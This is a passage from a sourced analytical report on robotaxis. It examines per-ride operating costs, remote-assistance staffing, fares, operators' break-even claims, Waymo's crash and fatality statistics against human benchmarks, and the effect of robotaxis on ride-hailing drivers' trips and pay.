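| Depot, cleaning and roadside help | $15,000 | About $41 a day |
| Insurance | $8,000 | Commercial policy |
| Maintenance and tyres | $6,000 | About 70,000 miles a year |
| Remote assistance | $4,100 | One worker on duty for every 43 cars, at $20 an hour |
| Charging | $3,000 | About 4 cents a mile |
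| **Total** | **$53,600** | **$7.34 a ride at 20 rides a day** |

If the car gives only 10 rides a day and the yearly costs stay the same, each ride costs $14.68. The increase could be slightly smaller, because a car that drives less uses less electricity and fewer tyres, but most of the costs don't depend on distance. The same yearly cost would come to $147 a ride if the car gave one ride a day, which was the rate per active car in Dubai's fleet in August.

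The car's price affects the cost of a ride less than how busy the car is. Using Morgan Stanley's figure of $125,000 for the Ojai instead of $70,000 adds $1.88 to the cost of each ride, and a $30,000 car like the RT6 would save $1.37. Halving the number of rides each car gives adds more than $7.

This makes rush hours a serious problem for a company that owns its fleet. If it buys enough cars for Friday evening, many will have no passengers on Tuesday morning. If it buys fewer, people will wait longer on Friday and may use a different app. A platform with human drivers can raise its prices on Friday to attract more drivers, then stop paying them when they go home.

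Empty driving is a much smaller expense. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 8.2 miles per ride, only 4.25 of them with a passenger. The total was up about 1.5 miles from about 6.7 the quarter before. On the assumptions above, charging and maintenance come to $1.23 a ride, so that increase would add less than 30 cents. A company can therefore afford a lot of empty mileage if it shortens the wait for the next passenger.

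### How many cars can one remote worker cover?

A remote assistance post staffed day and night at $20 an hour costs $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year. It adds less to the cost of each ride when more cars share it.

| Cars per remote worker on duty | Remote cost per ride, at 20 rides a day | Total cost per ride, at 20 rides a day | Total cost per ride, at 10 rides a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8.00 | $14.78 | $29.56 |
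| 10 | $2.40 | $9.18 | $18.36 |
| 30 | $0.80 | $7.58 | $15.16 |
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | $0.56 | $7.34 | $14.68 |

When each remote worker oversees three cars, remote staff alone cost $8 a ride, which offsets much of what the company saved by removing the driver. Raising the ratio to 10 cars per worker saves $5.60 a ride. Beyond 30 cars per worker, further increases save little, and a company would gain far more from a few extra rides per car.

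The $20 wage is an assumption, and the real average depends on where the remote staff work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Live in the Future allows only $1,867 per car per year, which equals 70 salaries of $80,000 spread over 3,000 cars. But 70 is the number of remote staff Waymo has on duty at any one time. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, so at that salary the cost would be more than four times as high.

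Waymo is the only American robotaxi company to have published this ratio with a matching fleet size. It does not disclose how often its remote staff step in, but its California filings contain partial data. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 25 rides.

That is roughly one stop per car per day. A worker covering 43 cars would handle fewer than two stops an hour, which suggests that each worker could cover more cars. But the filings may leave out requests that a car sends without stopping, and a company needs spare staff for when traffic lights fail and hundreds of cars need help at once. Stops also rose in line with miles driven, even though rides fell, so driving cars around empty doesn't reduce the need for remote staff.

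### What passengers pay

SoftwareSeni reports a comparison of San Francisco Bay Area fares in which the average ride cost $19.69 with Waymo, $17.47 with Uber and $15.47 with Lyft. Waymo's premium over Uber fell between June 2025 and early 2026, to 12.7%, and was close to zero on longer trips. A $2.22 tip for the Uber driver would make the two average prices equal. The IEA also found that robotaxis still cost more than other ride-hailing services in the United States and China, but that the gap was shrinking.

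Tesla was much cheaper, at $8.17, but its cars in the Bay Area have an employee behind the wheel. The fare is the price Tesla was willing to charge and doesn't measure the cost of a driverless ride. Passengers waited 15 minutes on average for a Tesla, compared with just under six for a Waymo, because Tesla had only about 160 cars for some 400 square miles.

Waymo's revenue suggests a slightly lower average fare nationwide. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026, with about 500,000 rides a week, which would be less than $14 a ride. At the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported that month, the average would be about $17.

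Either amount is well above the estimated $7.34, yet BCG found that most operators charge less than their operating costs. It puts those costs at around $5 to $10 per kilometre in the early years, or $34 to $68 for a 4.25-mile ride. Both estimates can be right, because BCG is describing services that are still small. With the yearly costs above, a ride would cost $34 if each car gave about four a day, which is quite possible in a city where a service has just opened. San Francisco is very different, with more than 1,200 busy cars.

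Some of the gap also comes from costs that the $7.34 leaves out. BCG estimates that starting commercial service in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million. Spread over four years of service by 200 cars, each giving 20 rides a day, that adds between $2.50 and $5 a ride. The operators and Uber don't publish their terms, but a platform that took 20% of a $20 fare would add another $4. Together, these would raise the cost to between $14 and $16 a ride and eliminate most of the profit on a Waymo ride, even before counting software development.

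Development is the biggest missing cost. Alphabet's "Other Bets", the group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to Parameter (2026). If the entire loss were Waymo's, it would equal about $500 for each of that year's 15 million rides. The real figure is lower because the group includes other businesses, and much of the money pays for software that future cars will also use. BCG expects an operator to need 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles across 10 to 15 cities before fares cover its operating costs. It estimates that an American robotaxi could by then cost as little as 80 cents per kilometre, or about $5.50 for the same 4.25-mile ride.

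### What "break-even per vehicle" means

Pony.ai announced in March 2026 that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Shenzhen, after doing so in Guangzhou the year before. Each car averaged 338 yuan (about $48) of net revenue and 23 orders a day over one month, according to *PONY AI Inc. Achieved Gen-7 Robotaxi UE Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026). That is less than 15 yuan, or about $2, per order. In calculating break-even, the company counts the declining value of the car and its driving system, charging, routine maintenance, remote assistance, insurance, ground staff, parking and network costs.

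The month ended on 28 February and included Chinese New Year, when extra travel raised demand, as Pony.ai acknowledges. But the holiday doesn't explain the whole result, because orders and revenue per car in Shenzhen reached new highs in March, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Pony.ai gives no amounts for individual costs, but its claim can be roughly tested. A car that costs 230,000 yuan, the company's target for 2027, loses 158 yuan of value a day over four years. That leaves 180 yuan a day for everything else. If remote staff cost 30 yuan an hour, they would cost 24 yuan per car each day with 30 cars per worker, 72 yuan with 10, and 240 yuan with three. The claim is believable with 30 cars per worker. With three, the ratio in China's national guidelines, each car would lose money.

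Even if Pony.ai's claim is correct, its calculation excludes the cost of research at head office, launching in new cities and expanding abroad, according to an analysis on 虎嗅网. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, 1.7 times its revenue, according to 凤凰网. A car that only breaks even contributes nothing towards those expenses, so adding more such cars would not make the company profitable.

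If Pony.ai reaches its goal of 3,500 cars by the end of 2026, each car would have to earn a profit of about 1,660 yuan a day to cover the same operating expenses. That is nearly five times the total daily revenue of a car in Shenzhen. With 50,000 cars, each would need to earn a profit of about 116 yuan a day. Robotaxis wouldn't have to cover all of the spending, because some of it supports Pony.ai's trucks and other products, but covering their share would still take a much larger fleet and a clear profit on each car.

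Pony.ai's accounts also don't show how much the rides bring in, because its robotaxi revenue of $17.8 million for the quarter combines fares with income from cars delivered to partners. Fare revenue grew by almost 400% in a year, but the company hasn't published the starting amount. When a partner buys the cars, it also takes on their loss of value, the largest cost in the test above. Further orders from those partners would therefore be better evidence that rides are profitable than Pony.ai's own calculation.

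Baidu said in late 2025 that Apollo Go had reached break-even per vehicle in Wuhan, but it did not publish the revenue, costs or rides per car behind the claim. Low vehicle costs make it plausible. A $30,000 car loses about $21 of value a day over four years, which is about what 10 rides bring in at Pony.ai's Shenzhen average. But the cars have to keep working, and the Wuhan stoppage showed that they may not. An idle RT6 still loses about $625 of value a month.

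## How safe are robotaxis?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's researchers and an independent institute both found this, using different methods. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for other companies' robotaxis, because those companies publish too little about how far their cars drive. Even Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths.

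### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, wrote its main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The study examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have had (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human benchmark for any crash type.

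Waymo updates these results on its website using mostly the same methods. The latest version covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly five times as many as the study. Loupia (2026) reported on it in September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
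| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark. The last row also depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's count, which would still be 90% lower than expected.

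People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where 93 were expected, and 9 with cyclists where 65 were expected. Rear-end crashes fell least, by 48%, and make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Software can keep a car from hitting the one in front but has much less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

### What would human drivers have done?

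The "expected" column is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

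Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Counted by crashes, their rate is one per 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with that rate.

Unreported crashes are a bigger problem, because robotaxi companies have had to tell NHTSA about even very minor collisions, while many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no correction,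 although drivers probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

The traffic data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the higher crash rates late at night. The five areas in the data, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, get little snow. The results also exclude freeways, where California stopped Waymo's driverless service in November 2026.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for judging whether Waymo's driving is safer than today's traffic. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no public data for making it.

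Waymo wrote a study of insurance claims with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, according to NBC Bay Area, so the study isn't independent either. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

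### Independent checks

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that IIHS paid for, uses Waymo's published mileage but takes its data on crashes by human drivers directly from state police records.

They also accounted for unreported crashes differently, by removing minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding missing ones to the human total. They read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower,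 almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own data.

The result depends on which crashes count:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Crashes people would or might report, plus minor ones with police involvement | About 113 | 2.3 | 44% lower |
| Crashes people would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
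| Only crashes people would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it compares every scrape a Waymo had with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The second row is a harsher test than the one IIHS used. The researchers found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report, and the row adds that share to Waymo's total. Waymo is still well ahead on this test, and the 44% figure is probably too low, since some officers may have come only because the car was driverless.

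A weakness of this method is that the companies write the crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of reports. Damage data indicated that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the operators' framing. The IIHS researchers may have been harder to mislead, but they also relied on the companies' descriptions.

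Jang's own comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it covers every American operator that files reports. Crashes during turns across oncoming traffic and crashes involving no other vehicle make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. Because the comparison uses only shares of crashes, it doesn't show how often any company's cars crash.

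The IIHS and Waymo comparisons differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result in any city. In the IIHS comparison, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, their weakest result apart from Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher but was based on just two crashes.

Much of this disagreement comes from the benchmark. The IIHS study used a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from giving more weight to busy districts. Waymo's approach is fairer for cars that drive mostly downtown, but it makes the size of the advantage depend on the weighting. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still 76% below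 the IIHS benchmark, though this was based on only five crashes.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well they drive. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. Empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Waymo's cars therefore have fewer serious collisions, but the injury figures somewhat overstate how much safer a passenger is.

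### Why deaths are harder to compare

In January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, the transport writer David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety question was still open. He added that even if robotaxis proved less dangerous, there were many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The IIHS results resolve much of the uncertainty about safety for Waymo's ordinary crashes, but not for deaths.

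Fatal crashes are so rare that a company's cars can drive a very long way without one by luck. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−rn), where *r* is the true rate of deaths per mile. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a company with no deaths in *n* miles can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3/*n*.

The US rate in 2023 was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a company would need about 238 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million). NHTSA's early estimates for later years are lower, at 1.20 for 2024 and about 1.1 for 2025. At 1.1, the company would need about 270 million miles.

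Waymo reached that distance in June 2026. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire, so its total in early December was probably around 360 million. That would be enough if nobody had died, but there have been at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding SUV ran into the vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and the crash killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The Waymo was stationary, as the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* confirms. This was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety operator.
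- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

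With three deaths, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 7.75/*n*. Waymo's observed rate over 360 million miles is about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, but the true rate could be as high as 2.2. To bring the limit below 1.1, Waymo would need about 700 million miles in total with no further deaths. At 4 million miles a week, the remaining miles would take more than a year and a half.

Other people's driving seems to have caused all three crashes. A fair comparison can exclude them only if it also excludes similar crashes from the national rate, which includes deaths in crashes where a blameless driver was waiting at a red light. Excluding them from the robotaxi figure alone would put the limit at about 0.8, well below the national rate.

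The IIHS data provide a better benchmark than the national rate, which covers rural highways and freeways as well as city streets. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 360 million miles would produce about eight fatal crashes, and Waymo had three. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer would be about 4%, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the list is missing even one fatal crash, that chance rises to about 10%.

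This evidence is encouraging but too weak to count as proof. Waymo still doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates leave out violations that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's recall of December 2025 was meant to stop its robotaxis from passing stopped school buses, but on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the new software had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête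 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The update may still have had an effect. Waymo has driven much further since then, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate whether violations per mile fell. Waymo replied that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. Children getting off a bus depend on every car stopping, so a fix that leaves repeated violations isn't good enough, even if it reduced the rate.

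Waymo had recalled its software three times before the school bus case. A robotaxi recall usually means installing new software on every car.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | Better prediction of how towed vehicles move |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Changes to the software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Better detection and avoidance of barriers |
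| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | New software, now under investigation |

The two cars in the first recall hit the truck within minutes of each other because both ran the same software and misjudged the same unusual sight. One human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. The confidence intervals above treat crashes as independent events, so they don't account for the risk that a bad update makes thousands of cars drive worse on the same day.

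Shared software can also stop many cars at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road. Waymo then changed the software to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed with less help. Baidu has not published the cause of the fault that stopped its cars in Wuhan, so passengers and other cities can't judge in the same way whether the company has fixed it.

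A stopped car is especially dangerous when it blocks an ambulance or fire engine, as in the Austin shooting. San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work in the first eight months of 2023. Robotaxi crash data won't include the death of a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a robotaxi. California's deadlines for moving cars out of emergency zones address these delays, but measuring them would require fire and ambulance services everywhere to record them.

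A crash rate may not show whether a more careful driver would have avoided a collision or made it less severe. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked SUV and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo's estimate suggests that the car reacted well, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school.

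### Tesla and the Chinese operators

American companies must report crashes to NHTSA but don't have to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but others don't, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, but whether that is a good or a bad record depends on how far the vehicles drove.

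Tesla's record is even harder to assess. Crashes involving its supervised Bay Area cars are little evidence of how safe its driverless cars in Austin are. In 2025 Tesla also had the descriptions of its Austin crashes redacted in the federal database as confidential business information, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened and how serious it was, but not what the car had done.

China has no public database like NHTSA's, so information comes mainly from the companies and the news. When an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025, the public learned of it from online videos. Baidu said later that year that its cars had one airbag deployment for about every 10 million km, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle involved. So Baidu's cars could be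 worse or better than Waymo's, depending on which airbags Baidu included. Even with a clear definition, the comparison would need a human benchmark from the same Chinese streets.

Waymo had about 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 robotaxis in the IEA's count, and its safety results don't show how safe the others are. Companies use different software on different roads, and their safety can differ greatly even in the same city. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The samples were small, at about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

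Teoh and colleagues recommend that American regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Researchers could then repeat the comparison for Tesla and Zoox. To do the same for fleets in China and the Gulf, they would need regulators there to impose similar rules.

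## What happens to drivers' work?

Robotaxis have replaced very little driving work worldwide. The 8,000 cars in the IEA's count could do the work of at most about 16,000 full-time drivers, in a trade that employs millions. The effect is much larger in a few cities, especially San Francisco, where Waymo provided about a fifth of ride-hailing trips in its service area by mid-2025. Drivers' pay has fallen in some cities with robotaxis, but it has also fallen in places without them, and the available studies don't clearly show how much of the decline is due to robotaxis.

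### How many drivers does one car replace?

A robotaxi in a busy American fleet gives about 20 rides a day, or 140 a week. A full-time driver's total is less certain. In California in 2019 and 2020, the average Uber driver made 15 trips a day in four to five hours of work, according to *Shared Roadways* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), an Eno Center for Transportation report that Lyft helped to fund. If a full-time driver also makes 15 trips a day, that is 75 in a five-day week, and one robotaxi replaces almost two drivers. If the driver keeps up the same hourly pace for eight hours a day, the weekly total is about 133, and one robotaxi replaces about one driver.

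Chinese figures point to the higher number. Human drivers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou average about 13 orders a day, according to a September 2026 article on 虎嗅网, while Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 in February.

If each robotaxi replaced one to two full-time drivers, 8,000 robotaxis would replace 8,000 to 16,000 drivers. The true number must be lower, because the count probably includes test cars and some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

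There is no good count of the world's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Uber paid about 8.8 million people in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, though that number probably includes couriers. China had issued 7.48 million ride-hailing licences by October 2024, as 虎嗅网 reported in October 2026, but many licence holders rarely drive. In Guangzhou, about 108,000 of 390,000 licence holders are online on an average day. The same share nationwide would mean about two million drivers a day. Similarly, at 13 orders per driver, China's 30.8 million daily orders would require about 2.4 million drivers. Apollo Go's total of 23 million rides up to September 2026 is smaller than the number of orders in China in one day.

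Robotaxis are still a small part of the market in Guangzhou, one of their main cities. Even if all 2,768 of Pony.ai's cars worldwide operated there and each gave 23 rides a day, they would provide only about 4% of the city's rides.

The share is larger in the United States, at least by the official count of drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of taxi and ride-hailing drivers to grow by just over 13%, or nearly 25,000, between 2023 and 2033, according to Truslow and Higgins. That implies there were about 190,000 drivers in 2023. Waymo's 4,000 cars could do the work of 2% to 4% of them.

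The official count must leave out most occasional drivers. BRG (2025), a consulting firm's analysis for an industry-backed campaign, found that about 1.6 million people in California alone completed at least one ride or delivery in a year on four large apps. Nearly 70% of them worked less than five hours a week.

How much a driver loses depends on how much of the household's income comes from driving. In a 2015 survey that Truslow and Higgins cite, two-thirds of American Uber drivers had another job. Chinese drivers depend on the work far more. The China New Employment Forms Research Centre surveyed more than 5,400 of them in 13 provinces and found that 77% had started after losing another job. Nearly 63% were the only person in their family with work.

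Truslow and Higgins expect full-time drivers to lose the most, because robotaxi fleets sized for ordinary demand would leave many Friday night rides to part-time drivers.

### Pay in the cities with the most robotaxis

Waymo provided 14,448 rides a day in San Francisco in June 2025, or 20.5% of ride-hailing trips within its service area. The IEA reports that Waymo overtook Lyft that year to become the city's second most-used ride-hailing service. BCG puts robotaxis at less than 1% of the city's taxi and ride-hailing fleet. Their share of trips can be much larger than their share of the fleet because a robotaxi is in service most of the day, while many registered drivers work only a few hours a week.

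The most detailed figures on pay come from Gridwise, a company that collects trip and earnings data from drivers. Gridwise (2026) compared five robotaxi cities with the whole country, using data from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the robotaxi cities and by 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay before expenses rose by about 2% nationwide but fell in three of the five cities.

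A later analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the two years to mid-2026 and adds the share of the fare that Uber and Lyft keep. The table combines both sets of results with the market shares from Truslow and Higgins.

| City | Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips in its service area, June 2025 | Drivers' hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Change in the platforms' fee rate, mid-2024 to mid-2026 |
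|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 20.5% | Fell | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | 6% | Fell | −12.9% |
| Austin | 4% | Did not fall | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | 2.4% | Fell | −3.3% |
| Atlanta | — | Did not fall | −28.7% |

San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose by 16% over the two years, though they should have done worst if robotaxis were the main reason for falling pay. Tidmarsh (2026), also using Gridwise data, reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers in Los Angeles, where Waymo had a much smaller share, have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

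Waymo alone cannot explain the fall in Los Angeles drivers' trips per hour, which was nearly 10% in a year. Even if Waymo's share had doubled to about 5% by the end of 2025, and every Waymo ride had been taken from a human driver, Waymo would account for only half of the fall. The rest must have other causes, such as weaker demand or more drivers competing for the same passengers.

Lower platform fees probably explain only part of the 16% rise in San Francisco drivers' earnings. The median fare stayed at $16.95 while the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. If the platforms deducted nothing else, drivers would have kept about 10% more per trip, so the rest of the rise probably came from more trips or longer hours. Average earnings can also rise when people who drive only a few hours a week quit, because they drop out of the data. Gridwise doesn't report how many drivers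 left.

Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees because Waymo was taking their customers. If so, competition from robotaxis has helped the drivers who stayed, at the platforms' expense. But fees also fell sharply in Atlanta, where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber. Gridwise also warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

Truslow and Higgins argue that drivers do better when robotaxis and human drivers share one app. They cite an earlier Gridwise report, for the year to July 2025, in which trips per hour rose in Austin and Phoenix but fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles. This evidence is weak because Austin had only about 100 Waymo cars at the time and Phoenix had a shared service only temporarily. Pay per trip still fell in both cities, and The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reported from the same data that hourly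 pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% across the four cities. Lyft would benefit if regulators accepted the argument, since its business is running such an app.

### Did Waymo take rides from drivers or create new ones?

A robotaxi ride takes work from a driver only if the passenger would otherwise have paid a driver. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tests this with emailed receipts from regular Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

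| Average rides per person | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo users: Uber, Lyft and Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11% |
| Non-users: Uber and Lyft | 12.9 | 11.4 | −12% |

Waymo users cut their Uber trips by 13.8%, and the other group cut theirs by 13.2%. Because the difference is so small, it at first seems that Waymo took almost no work from Uber's drivers.

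The receipts also give a rough estimate of how many Waymo rides were new. If the Waymo users had cut back as much as everyone else, they would have averaged about 20 rides in the first half of 2026. They averaged 25.3, so about five were extra. Subtracting their Uber trips leaves at most 9.3 rides that could have been with Waymo. So more than half of their Waymo rides were new, and the rest probably replaced Lyft or Uber trips.

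That estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful. The Waymo users chose to try the service and already used Uber much more than the other group. Someone who sells a car or starts going out more will take more rides of every kind and is also more likely to try a new service. YipitData describes its results as associations and warns that later Waymo customers may behave differently.

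By June 2025, human drivers had lost about 11% of their trips in Waymo's San Francisco service area if half of Waymo's rides there replaced trips with a human driver, and about 20% if all of them did.

Taxi and limousine firms in San Francisco had 7% more workers in 2024 than a year earlier and paid out 14% more in total, according to official data. But such figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are independent contractors, and Waymo was much smaller then.

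### Other reasons for falling pay

Gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 large American metropolitan areas in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Most of those areas can't have had a large robotaxi service, since Waymo carried the public in only five that year. In Nashville, drivers' earnings were shrinking before Waymo opened there, according to a local report described in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025).

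Platforms' own pay rules can affect drivers' earnings far more than robotaxis have so far. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that when Lyft guaranteed some drivers minimum earnings and gave them clearer information about their pay, their hourly earnings rose by 18% to 81%. The changes in Gridwise's city comparisons are mostly below 10%.

In China, the main problem is that there are too many drivers. Orders have barely grown, and transport officials in several cities have warned people against joining the trade. In the first half of 2026, drivers in Yuxi, a small south-western city not known for robotaxis, took in about 209 yuan ($30) a day before paying for the car, electricity and commission. That was 7.9% less than in the previous six months.

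Official figures show that average daily revenue per ride-hailing car in Wuhan declined over the first five months of 2026, even though Apollo Go's robotaxi service there stopped at the start of April. If robotaxis had been holding down drivers' takings, revenue should have recovered after that. The figures don't rule out some effect, because demand changes with the seasons and revenue might have fallen further with Apollo Go still running. But too few orders shared among too many drivers explains the decline better than robotaxis do.

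### The jobs that robotaxis create

*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026), an article in Market Business News, describes two George Washington University studies of the work that remains when a taxi has no driver.

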